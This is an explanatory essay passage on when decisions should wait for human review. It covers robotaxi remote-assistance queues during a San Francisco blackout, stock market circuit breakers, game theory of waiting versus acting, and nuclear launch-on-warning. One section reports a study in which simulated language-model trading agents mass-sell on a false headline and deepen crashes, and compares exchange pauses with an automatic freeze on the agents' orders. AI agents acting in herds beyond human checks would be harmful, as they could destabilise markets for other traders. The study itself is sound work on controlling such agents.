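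In a simulation of content moderation, the best fixed threshold had an average cost of 58.4, compared with 27.0 for a rule that also accounted for the queue and 26.1 for one that accounted for both the queue and the software's reliability. Almost all the reduction in cost therefore came from accounting for the queue, although adding reliability cut severe errors from 4.7% to 2.5%. The fixed threshold kept an average of only 0.22 cases in the queue and had a severe error rate of 41%, so it did worse mainly because it sent too few cases to reviewers. These figures are only illustrative, because the costs are invented and the paper puts the team's capacity at 7.5 cases a minute, although five reviewers who each settle 1.2 can handle only 6.

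In both models, the software can always make the decision if no reviewer is free. For a robotaxi at a dark junction, that means crossing without confirmation. If the software can't determine whether crossing is safe, the car needs a third option, such as pulling over, which neither model includes.

### What changed after the blackout

Waymo's main response was a software update, announced for its whole fleet, that gives cars information about regional power outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". The update presumably lets more cars proceed without human confirmation, although Waymo did not say in the announcement that it had dropped the checks altogether. According to KQED, the company said that its cars had made the 7,000 crossings in December without incident. That is encouraging, but people had confirmed some of those crossings, so they are only limited evidence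 of how safely the cars cross without confirmation.

Waymo also said that it had improved its staffing for major incidents. KQED reported in March 2026 that the company employed 70 remote operators, some of them in the Philippines, for about 3,000 cars across the United States. If all 70 were on duty and each request took two minutes, they could handle 2,100 requests an hour, which would be enough if every car sent one request every two hours. But the 829 cars in the outage area would exceed that capacity if each sent three requests an hour. Waymo told city supervisors that it can add operators when demand rises, and that the operators' location made no difference in December. It did not say how many it had added for surges. According to SFCTA's summary, the company has also created a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

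Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes the engineer Missy Cummings on the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance. California had already addressed part of the problem in 2024 with AB 1777, which gave companies until 1 July 2026 to set up a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The law's text on FindLaw requires a remote human operator to answer within 30 seconds and be able to immobilise the car, move it as the official directs, or let the official move it.

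A 30-second limit requires a lot of spare capacity. In the simple queueing model, a single operator who spends two minutes on each call can answer 95% of calls in time only if fewer than two calls arrive per hour. A larger team could be busier, but its operators would still often be idle on normal days. The rule covers calls from officials and not the cars' own requests, so it wouldn't have shortened the queue for confirmations in December, though it might well have helped the ambulance.

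Waiting has caused trouble again since the law's deadline. Clark (2026) reports in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* that about a dozen Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic on 4 July 2026, and some ran out of battery and had to be towed. If a car waits long enough for an answer, it may no longer be able to act on it.

Later that month, a member of Congress introduced a bill to set national standards for how driverless cars deal with emergency services, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). California went further in the autumn with SB 1246, which will fine companies whose cars block emergency services for more than 30 minutes, Moon (2026) reports in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. Companies will also need local technicians and must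 notify officials of system-wide failures. The law takes effect in July 2028. Such fines make companies bear some of the cost their queues impose on others, a cost that Wang and Rachev's rule includes.

Meanwhile, GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a *Fast Company* investigation, reports that the fleet has grown to more than 4,000 cars. It cites Cummings's estimate that each stall takes about 20 minutes to resolve on average. San Francisco now keeps robotaxis away from large events by marking off areas on their maps, so fewer cars might need help in the same place.

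Waymo tried something similar when heavy rain flooded parts of the city on 18 November 2026. It reduced its fleet in advance because of the forecast, then paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Some cars still blocked flooded streets. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes them as apparently unable or unwilling to drive through the water, so faster answers from operators might not have freed them. A smaller fleet limits how many cars can get stuck, but Waymo could reduce it in time only because the storm was forecast. It had no such warning of the substation fire, which happened when hundreds of cars were already on the road.

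## Do trading halts calm markets or unsettle them?

Stock exchanges sometimes stop everyone from trading on purpose, whereas Waymo's cars stalled because each one separately asked for help. If prices fall far enough, a rule suspends trading, including automated trades made without human approval, so that people have time to find out what is happening. Exchanges keep detailed records of orders and prices, so economists have measured the effects of these pauses more closely than those of most other delays.

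### How a halt starts

The United States introduced market-wide trading halts, or circuit breakers, in 1988, after the Dow Jones index lost more than 20% on Black Monday the previous October. Vereckey explains the current rule in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. Trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and ends for the day if it reaches 20%.

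A separate rule called Limit Up-Limit Down pauses trading in individual stocks. For large companies, according to Wang and Saxena (2026) in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, the price may not move more than 5% away from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading in the stock stops for five minutes. A slow decline over a whole day can therefore trigger the market-wide halt without pausing any individual stock.

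Other countries have their own versions. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) lists the rules of dozens of exchanges. Daily price limits, which are especially common in Asia, let people keep trading a share, but only at prices within a fixed distance of the previous day's.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell more than 5% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The CFTC and SEC, which regulate US futures and share trading, investigated and published their first account in *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

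Prices had already been falling that day because of worries about European government debt. The fall accelerated shortly after 2:30 p.m. Sell orders far outnumbered buy orders in E-mini futures, contracts that track the S&P 500, and some of the most active traders partly withdrew. One account that was only selling made up about 9% of the trading between 2:32 and 2:51, and it kept selling as the price recovered.

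At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago exchange where E-minis trade paused trading in them for five seconds. The software is designed to interrupt chains of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level. One such sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next investor's order, and so on. The software pauses trading when the next sales in the chain would carry the price outside a set range, regardless of how far the price has already fallen. For the E-mini, that range was six points in either direction.

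In slides for a public meeting, SEC and CFTC (2010) date the start of the E-mini's recovery to the five-second pause. This is the best-known evidence that a halt can help, but human reflection can hardly be the reason, because five seconds gave people almost no time to think. The pause more likely helped by interrupting the chain of automatic sales and giving buyers' orders time to arrive. The price may also have been about to turn anyway, since we can't know what would have happened without the pause.

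Individual shares took longer to recover. About 86% of securities never fell as much as 10% below their 2:40 price, but some of the others traded for as little as one cent. These trades were against "stub quotes", placeholder prices that dealers post without expecting anyone to accept them. Such trades continued after 2:50, more than four minutes after the pause in futures.

A slowdown on a single exchange may even have made matters worse. The New York Stock Exchange briefly slows trading in a share when its price moves too fast. Some people told the regulators that this had sent sell orders to other exchanges, where there were fewer buyers. Others thought it had gathered buyers who absorbed some of the selling. The CFTC and SEC left the question open in their preliminary report. As with Antonio's gold purchase, a hold that covers only one route may move the activity instead of stopping it.

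The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger because the Dow fell 9.2%, short of the 10% threshold at the time. *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1* (2020), published by the US exchange operator IEX, describes a consensus that a halt would have been better. Regulators lowered the thresholds afterwards, and single-share pauses were also introduced.

### Why traders might rush towards a halt

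The main argument against circuit breakers is that traders who expect to be locked in may sell while they still can, which brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect, a market's tendency to move faster as it nears a halt.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen even if every trader behaves sensibly. An early draft (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) details the mechanism using a model with two groups of investors who disagree about how fast a company's dividends will grow. The optimists borrow to buy more shares, which is reasonably safe while the market is open because they can sell a few whenever the price drops. The share price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth.

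The optimists can't sell during a halt. If bad news arrived while the market was closed, they might be unable to repay their loans, so none of them will enter a halt with borrowed money. They must first sell the shares they bought with it, and only the pessimists can buy them. The price when trading stops therefore has to be one the pessimists consider fair, however little of the market's wealth they own.

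Suppose optimists hold 80% of the wealth and think a share is worth $100, while pessimists think it is worth $90. In normal trading the price is about $98, but at the moment of a halt it must be $90. As a halt becomes more likely, the price has to drop by up to $8 without any news about the company. If the two groups were equally wealthy, the normal price would be about $95 and the drop only $5. The drop is therefore larger when pessimists hold less of the wealth.

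The optimists anticipate this and start to sell before the price reaches the threshold. Bad news then lowers the price for two reasons, because the company is worth less and because a halt is more likely. As a result, the price swings more from minute to minute near the threshold, and the market is more likely to reach it than it would be without a circuit breaker. This increase in likelihood is negligible when the price is far from the threshold, and it disappears when the price is almost there because the market would probably have fallen that far anyway.

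In the draft's model, a tight threshold makes a very large gap between the day's highest and lowest prices less likely, simply because trading stops. But it can significantly increase how much prices typically fluctuate while the market is open, so a regulator who checked only the daily range could conclude the rule was working well.

Chen and his co-authors tested the model on records of E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. Market-wide halts are too rare to study directly, so they measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. According to Vereckey, volatility rose as the distance shrank, and rose faster close to the threshold. Trading also became heavier, and price changes leaned more towards large falls. These results fit the model, but traders would probably be nervous after a 6% fall since the previous day even without a circuit breaker, so the pattern is weaker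 evidence that the circuit breaker is the cause.

The published version concludes that circuit breakers can leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on why they trade. Some people sell because they have taken on more risk than they can bear, and a halt leaves them with that risk. Others trade on mistaken beliefs, and a halt may save them from losing money.

### Four days in China

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent year for its stock market. A 5% fall in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the rule's first day, the index reached the 5% threshold, and after the halt it took only seven minutes of trading to reach the 7% threshold. On 7 January it reached both again, and the session was over within 30 minutes. The regulator suspended the rule the same day.

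This pattern is consistent with the magnet effect. Once the first halt ended, a further fall of two percentage points would shut the market until the next day, so anyone who needed to sell had a strong reason to hurry. US circuit breakers were triggered only once before 2020, and the pattern was similar. On 27 October 1997, the Dow took more than five hours to fall 350 points, which triggered a 30-minute halt. It lost another 200 points within 24 minutes of reopening, and trading ended for the day. But prices steadied the next day, so the closure may have helped.

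Chen and colleagues warn that regulators may set these thresholds too tight if they use past prices to estimate how often the market will fall 5%. Those prices come from a time when nobody was rushing to sell before a halt, so regulators will underestimate how often the rule will operate. Chen told Vereckey that China should have a wider threshold than the United States because its market is more volatile to begin with.

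Even so, it isn't certain that the circuit breaker caused the Chinese collapses. Sifat and Mohamad list two studies of 2016 data, one that found a magnet effect and one that didn't. A third study, by Wang, Xu and Zhang, used records of individual orders. It found that the halts neither relieved selling pressure nor slowed the fall, and that they seemed to worsen the imbalance between buyers and sellers in individual shares.

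### How common is the magnet effect?

Sifat and Mohamad tabulate 33 empirical studies, of which 21 find a magnet effect and 12 do not. Most of the studies concern limits on individual shares, so this count can't be used to determine whether market-wide halts are harmful. The evidence is weaker for futures, where three of the five studies find no effect. Futures traders can often switch to a similar contract, so they may be less afraid of being locked in.

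Some researchers have found the opposite, a mild "repellant effect" in which prices turn back as they approach a limit. Arak and Cook saw this in US Treasury bond futures on mornings after large overnight price changes. One study of Malaysian shares found signs of both effects. Brogaard and Roshak compared large US shares before and after single-share limits were introduced, using shares without limits as a control. They found that well-informed traders seemed to hold back near a limit to avoid triggering it.

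Buyers can also cause a magnet effect. In a study of the New York Stock Exchange in 1997, Goldstein and Kavajecz found that buyers cancelled an unusual number of standing orders in the nine minutes before the Dow approached its threshold. With fewer buy orders left, the price can fall faster even if nobody is selling more.

Sifat and Mohamad conclude that researchers are far from agreement, partly because few studies can show what would have happened without the halt rule. Views differ, for example, on the US halts of March 2020, when the market fell far enough at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic to trigger the circuit breaker four times in ten days. Chen saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped working properly before the halts, and thinks it would probably have been fine without them. WFE, the trade body for the world's stock exchanges, says its own research shows the halts were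 effective. Its members operate these halts, so it has an interest in the answer.

### When the traders are language models

People now let AI agents trade for them. The US broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts of this kind by September 2026. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents based on language models and found that none described a way to stop trading without waiting for the model to respond. In one popular design, a decision takes over four minutes.

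To see what this might do to a market, they first asked three models what they would do with 300 shares in various situations. When shown a false report that the company was under investigation, DeepSeek's and Google's models always sold, and OpenAI's sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole holding. When there was no news, DeepSeek's model often sold if the price had dropped sharply and it was already losing money, whereas OpenAI's did nothing.

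Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading in one share with a true value of $100. Each agent decided every four minutes, following the measured probabilities. The other traders included "value traders", who buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above. This table shows how far the price fell below $100, on average, when the agents behaved like DeepSeek's model.

| | After a false headline | In a crash that starts elsewhere |
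|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| 400 agents, with the exchange's single-share pause | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| 400 agents, with an automatic freeze on their orders | 1.1% | 9.2% |

The 9.2% crash is modeled on the one in 2010. With 400 agents that sold as the price fell, it became nearly twice as deep. Agents that behaved like OpenAI's model did not deepen it, because that model ignored price changes. All three models caused a crash after the false headline, because hundreds of agents sold everything within the same four minutes, faster than the value traders could buy.

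The exchange's pause did not start in any of 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The rule compares the price with its average over the previous five minutes. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price and the gap stayed too small to trigger the pause. In the crash that started elsewhere, the price dropped more abruptly, and the pause started about twice per run and prevented some of the extra fall.

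The automatic freeze worked much better. It blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes, without consulting the language model, if the price falls within 60 seconds by more than three times its standard deviation over a minute of calm trading. The agents' ordinary trades sometimes move the price that much, so the freeze also interrupts trading when nothing is wrong. This happened 0.6 times per calm hour with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with Google's model, which trades more. Raising the limit to five standard deviations reduced these figures to 0.2 and 1.5.

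What an agent does when it reaches a limit also matters. Wang and Saxena tested a rule that stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3%, and it prevented the agents from deepening the crash. When a stop-loss rule made agents sell at the same point instead, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each round of forced sales pushed more agents to their limits.

Faster models did not solve the problem either. When the DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four, the crash deepened to 35.9% because they sold sooner as prices fell. Putting the agents on different schedules helped more. When each agent had its own interval of between one and ten minutes, the false headline caused a crash in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, but in 97% of runs with 600.

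The simulation could not show a magnet effect because the questions given to the models never mentioned a halt, so the simulated agents had no reason to sell early for fear of one. Agents that knew about the freeze might rush to place orders before it. The freeze also applies only to the agents, so the value traders can keep buying during it, which they could not do if the whole market closed. The results therefore support freezing the agents more than they support closing exchanges.

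### Other ways to trigger a halt

Chen doubts that the price level alone is a good basis for a halt. A 5% fall may be a sign of panic in a quiet market but ordinary news in one that often moves 3% in a day. A trigger based on volatility would compare the latest price changes with the usual ones. The automatic freeze in the simulation works this way. Germany's Xetra exchange also adjusts its limits to volatility, according to Sifat and Mohamad. A 2018 study of shares there and in Spain found no magnet effect, but one study can't show that the type of trigger was the reason.

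Traders who expect a volatility trigger to halt the market could still set it off by rushing to sell, because their selling raises volatility. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, who developed an early model of this "magnet effect", suggested giving regulators some discretion over when to halt trading so that traders couldn't predict the exact moment. That would make it harder to sell just before a halt, but other investors couldn't plan for it either.

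In 1992, Ananth Madhavan proposed instead that an exchange switch to occasional auctions when trading becomes disorderly. The exchange would collect orders for a while and then match them at a single price. Investors would have to wait for the next auction, but they would not be shut out completely, so they would have less reason to flee beforehand.

### What carries over to other decisions

Market evidence supports the fairly narrow lesson that an announced trigger can change people's behaviour before any delay begins. Suppose a bank announces that from next month it will hold every transfer above $10,000 for review. Some customers will hurry to send large sums this month, as traders do in the magnet effect. Later, others will split a $15,000 payment in two to stay below the limit. The bank can't reliably predict how many payments it will hold by counting last year's large transfers, because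 customers made those before the rule existed.

This requires people who can see the trigger approaching and act before it is reached. Traders can watch the index's loss approach 7% and sell within seconds, and their sales bring the halt closer for everyone because all trades affect the same price. A patient with internal bleeding does not bleed faster because a doctor is about to review the case, and someone waiting for a welfare decision usually can't see how close the file is to being flagged. A doctor or caseworker might still adjust an entry to avoid triggering a review, but that would not push other patients or claimants towards the threshold.

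The advantages of a market halt don't transfer easily to decisions about people either. After the Flash Crash, exchanges cancelled trades at prices at least 60% below those of 2:40 p.m., but nobody can undo an operation or give back months spent in jail. A pause can also improve a market by itself, because buyers may arrive while it lasts. A benefit claim doesn't get stronger while it waits for review, and the claimant still has to pay rent during the delay.

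## Can one side afford to wait when its rivals may not?

Traders who sell before a halt act partly on what they expect other traders to do. A lone decision-maker can work out the value of waiting without predicting what anyone else will do. In the contract example, nobody could take the contract away while the company checked it. When a rival can act during the wait, the value of waiting also depends on how likely the rival is to wait.

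### A game for two players

Suppose two rivals each have a system that can act now or wait for human review. They choose at the same time, and neither knows what the other will do. This table shows what each choice is worth to the rival who makes it.

| | Rival waits | Rival acts |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 0 |
| Act | 8 | 4 |

Both players do best if both wait. But compared with acting, waiting gains only 2 if the rival also waits (10 instead of 8) and loses 4 if the rival acts (0 instead of 4). If the rival waits with probability p, waiting is worth 10p on average, and acting is worth 8p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 4p. Waiting is therefore better only if p is above two-thirds.

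Game theorists call this an assurance game. Two players both wait and get 10 if they trust each other, but both act and get 4 if they don't. With the same payoffs, raising each player's confidence in the other from 60% to 70% is enough to change the result.

Now suppose that acting while the rival waits is worth 12 instead of 8. Acting is then worth 4 + 8p, which is more than the 10p from waiting for any p. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players act and get 4, although they would each get 10 if both waited. Assurances don't help, because a player certain that the rival will wait still gains 2 by acting.

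The players need an enforceable commitment. If an outside body imposed a fine of 3 on anyone who acted, acting while the rival waited would be worth only 9, and waiting would be best as long as the rival was at least 50% likely to wait. With a fine of more than 4, waiting would be best whatever the rival did.

Even in an assurance game, a promise to wait is weak evidence of intent if the player gives up nothing by making it. A player who secretly plans to act would make the same promise, because that player gets 8 if the rival waits and only 4 if the rival acts. A step that the rival can see and that makes acting harder is more convincing.

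### Fear of the other side's fear

Two players who both want to wait may still act, because each may fear that the other will act, fear that the other has the same fear, and so on. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling analysed whether these compounding fears could multiply a small initial chance of war, even between two rational players who understood their predicament. The paper became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

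A variation on the assurance game shows how this could happen. Suppose 15% of governments are aggressive and will attack no matter what they expect their rival to do, 20% are nervous, and 65% are ordinary. Ordinary governments have the payoffs in the table. Nervous ones value attacking first at 9.5 instead of 8, so they wait only if they are at least 89% sure that their rival will wait too. No government knows which kind its rival is.

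Because 15% of governments are aggressive, a rival is at most 85% likely to wait, which is too low for nervous governments, so they attack. That lowers the chance that a rival waits to 65%, just below the two-thirds that an ordinary government needs, so ordinary governments attack too, and no government waits. If only 10% of governments were aggressive and 70% were ordinary, a nervous government could be 90% sure that its rival would wait, and all but the aggressive governments could wait.

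A government with a warning system still has to guess whether an attack is coming. *The Strategy of Conflict* points out that such a system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. Spending more can reduce both errors, but for a given budget, stricter criteria against one generally make the other more likely. A government that becomes more afraid of missing an attack will tend to accept weaker evidence of one, which gives its rival more reason to fear an attack launched by mistake.

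### Races between companies

The players so far choose only once, but companies considering a new technology can also choose when to adopt it. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) examines what happens when either of two companies can adopt first.

Suppose a technology gets cheaper every year, and the first of two companies to adopt it makes the profit shown here. The second makes 20.

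| Year of first adoption | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company's profit | 10 | 20 | 30 | 38 | 40 |

A company with no rival would wait until year 5. But if a company expects its rival to adopt then, it does better to adopt in year 4 and make 38 instead of 20. The rival can reason the same way and adopt in year 3. This continues back to year 2, when going first is worth no more than going second. The race to be first eliminates the entire gain from waiting, and both companies make 20, which is the "rent equalization" of the paper's title.

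Fudenberg and Tirole also found that the race isn't inevitable. If the gain from going first is small enough, it is an equilibrium for both companies to adopt late, meaning neither can gain by changing its plan alone. For example, if both could make 45 by adopting together in year 8, neither would want to go first for 40. As in the assurance game, each company needs to be confident that the other will wait. The result about equal profits holds for two companies but doesn't generally hold for more than two.

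Mason and Weeds (2003) applied the same idea to irreversible investments with uncertain returns. They found that the threat of a rival investing first reduces the option value of waiting and may eliminate it.

Competition can make companies invest sooner or wait longer. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 1999) models two companies with competing research projects. In one equilibrium, one company invests before the other, and competition reduces the value of waiting. In another, both wait longer than a company without a rival would, because investing could provoke the other into a race.

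### Waiting for someone else to go first

Rivals may also delay because they hope to learn from one another. Suppose a second company is considering a contract identical to the one in the earlier example, and each company can learn whether the contract is good only from the other's experience. Signing now is still worth 28. Signing later is worth 54 to a company that has learned from the other and 25.2 to one that has not.

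If the other company signs now with probability q, waiting is worth 54q + 25.2(1 − q). This is more than 28 once q exceeds about 10%, so each company would much rather watch than go first. If nothing determines who goes first, each company signs now with a probability of about 10% in equilibrium. More than 80% of the time, neither signs or learns anything. Each company gets 28 on average, no more than if it had signed immediately, so competing to go second eliminates the benefit of learning.

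They would do better to toss a coin to decide who signs first, which would be worth 41 to each on average. The loser would have no reason to back out, because waiting alongside the winner is worth only 25.2.

In *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, Chamley and Gale (1994) examined this problem with any number of players. In their model, a player's decision to invest reveals to the others that it has seen something encouraging. Each player's payoff depends only on its own action and the state of the world, so nobody gains from investing first. Players wait to see what others do, which is inefficient because delay is costly. Lecture notes from Ohio State University give the example of a recession in which some firms find risky but profitable opportunities. Each firm hopes to see others invest first, but if they all wait, nobody learns anything and the recession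 continues.

Adding more players doesn't solve the problem, because Chamley and Gale found that beyond a certain number, extra players only increase the number who delay. Similarly, in the contract example with 11 companies, each signs now with a probability of only about 1%, so the chance that a company will see at least one other sign is still about 10%. In Chamley and Gale's limiting case, a period of low investment ends in either a surge or a collapse. Investment in Bernanke's energy example is volatile in the same way, but those investors were waiting for outside news, which would arrive whatever they did.

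Whether rivals act too early or too late depends on what they gain by moving first. *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare* (Thijssen, Huisman and Kort, 2003) models a market in which the first company to invest may win a larger share, while the second learns from the first company's experience. In equilibrium, the companies either race to invest first or each wait for the other to invest.

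### Minutes to decide on a nuclear launch

Leaders warned of a nuclear attack face the pressure of a race, and nobody can undo a launch. Under a policy of launch on warning, a country fires its missiles after detecting an attack but before the incoming warheads land. The United States keeps this option and calls it "launch under attack". According to *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023), the country adopted the posture in 1979 because it feared that a surprise Soviet attack would destroy its land-based missiles and command posts.

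*Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, by Brown and Lewis, notes that land-based missiles can travel between Russia and the United States in less than 30 minutes. Brown and Lewis say the American launch process takes two minutes for missiles on land and 12 for those on submarines. Falcone and colleagues allow at least five minutes for a launch, which leaves 25 for satellites and radar to detect the attack, operators to assess it, officers to reach the president, and the president to decide. Bruce Blair, a former launch control officer, told The Japan Times (2017) that the president would have at most ten minutes.

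The delay loss is small until the deadline and may then become enormous. According to a Carnegie Endowment article (2019), if an attack killed the president before a decision was made, getting one from a successor would be very difficult. But a president who launches before the deadline cannot recall the missiles.

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently looked like rocket flames to the satellites' sensors. Nobody knows whether Soviet leaders would have launched missiles if Petrov had reported an attack, since they might have doubted the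 warning too.

Petrov did not defer the decision. He had to report within minutes, and he could not be sure he was right until no missiles arrived. His judgement depended on how plausible an attack seemed before the alarm, and that can change quickly. Suppose a warning system detects nearly every real attack and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in 100,000, an alarm has about a 1% chance of being real. If leaders in a crisis think the chance of an attack is one in 1,000, the same alarm should raise their estimate to about 50%. False alarms are therefore most dangerous when the two sides already fear each other. Petrov's came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner.

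### Ways to gain time

The US Congress asked for a study of how to give presidents longer to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the government, produced *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) in response. Some of the study's suggestions, such as better sensors and earlier recognition of signs of a coming attack, would provide more time. Others, such as training senior advisers and preparing a crisis handbook, would help a president use the same minutes better. More ready-to-strike non-nuclear weapons could also reduce the need for a hurried nuclear decision in a few cases.

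Falcone and colleagues prefer a more radical change called "decide under attack", proposed by retired Admiral James Winnefeld. After a warning, the president could order a delayed strike and cancel it if the warning proved false. If the attack was real and killed the president or cut communications, the military would still carry out the order. The president would no longer have to choose between launching on uncertain evidence and perhaps losing the ability to respond.

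Unlike a held payment, a delayed strike under this proposal goes ahead unless someone stops it. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy might exploit this by convincingly faking an attack across several warning systems and then disrupting communications. They reply that if the attack was fake, other means of communication would still be working, and the delay would give the president time to use them. That seems plausible, but the plan's safety then depends on a cancellation getting through.

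A president can also "ride out" an attack, responding only after the warheads have landed. This removes the danger of retaliating against a false alarm. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the United States could still strike back with its remaining forces, although any nuclear explosion on its territory would be a catastrophe.

### The case for a fast response

Chambers and colleagues advise against giving up the ability to launch quickly because, they argue, it complicates an enemy's planning and so makes an attack less likely. If an enemy believed that the United States always waited, it might hope to destroy enough missiles and command posts to escape serious retaliation. A policy of waiting could then give leaders more time to make a better decision but also make them face that decision more often.

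The Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On "Hair Trigger" Alert* makes a similar argument and denies that the United States relies on launch on warning. The missiles can be launched within minutes of an order, but the president has other options and does not have to launch at the first warning. Falcone and colleagues think that having the option to launch on warning puts pressure on a president, who would face strategic and political consequences for hesitating.

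Much of the disagreement is about what deters an attacker. If the certainty of retaliation is the main deterrent, a slow response that cannot fail is as good as a quick one. But Chambers and colleagues also want to be able to destroy enemy nuclear forces before the enemy uses them, which requires speed. That ability also gives the enemy a reason to launch early, so it may deter an attack in calm times but encourage one in a crisis.

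### How survivable forces change the game

Forces that can survive a first strike make waiting less dangerous. In the assurance game, a player who waits while the rival acts gets a payoff of 0. If hiding or protecting its weapons raises that payoff to 2, waiting is best when the rival's chance of waiting is at least one-half, rather than two-thirds. With a payoff of 3, the required chance falls to one-third, and with 4 or more, waiting is never worse than acting. A country with secure forces can therefore wait with less trust in its rival, though these payoffs only compare one terrible outcome with another.

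Survivable forces also reduce the rival's payoff from attacking first. If that payoff falls from 12 to 9, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, in which waiting is best if the other side is at least 80% likely to wait. Protecting missiles can therefore make waiting the best choice, which no promise could do in the original dilemma.

Submarines at sea are the usual example of a force that could survive a first strike, because an attacker would struggle to find them all. Falcone and colleagues also cite simulations by MIT researchers in which hundreds of American missiles in underground silos would probably survive one. If that is right, the original reason for launch under attack is much weaker than it was in 1979.

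By the same logic, and contrary to the usual view of disarmament, a higher limit on missiles can be safer than a lower one. Schelling argued that the important number in a treaty limiting both sides' missiles is how many would survive a first strike. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. If both sides have 150, an attacker that fires everything leaves an average of 75, which is too few. If both have 300, an average of 150 survive. The higher limit's advantage can disappear if each missile carries several warheads that can hit separate targets.

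One country's defences can also make another's forces less secure. According to the encyclopedia article *Launch on warning*, the US Department of Defense reported in December 2025 that China was moving towards a launch-on-warning posture. The article links the move partly to American missile defences and long-range precision weapons, which reduce the chance that Chinese missiles would survive an attack and reach their targets. Even if the United States developed these systems to protect itself, they give China less time to wait, which could make a Chinese false alarm more dangerous to both countries.

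### What the United States and China have promised

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's foreign ministry published nearly the same sentence, and Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* reproduces both versions. A US official said the two countries had never made this statement before, according to a transcript from The American Presidency Project.

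Both sides put the 2024 commitment in writing, but in separate summaries of a meeting rather than a treaty. Neither summary describes how to check or enforce the commitment. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024) reported that it was unclear whether further talks or action would follow.

The evidence for a wider agreement in November 2026 is weaker. President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the result in a television interview. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent as saying that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that this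 agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is more general. In it, Xi calls on the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, but it includes nothing about military decisions. The leaders may well have agreed to what Bessent described, but so far the only public evidence is one American official's statement.

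Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that day. The text, which the White House published as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) and Xinhua also published, reaffirms that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". It promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but sets no date for it, and does not mention AI or human control. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

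None of these statements gives anyone more time to decide. A president who approves a launch four minutes after an alarm has still kept the decision under human control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Liao also warned that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

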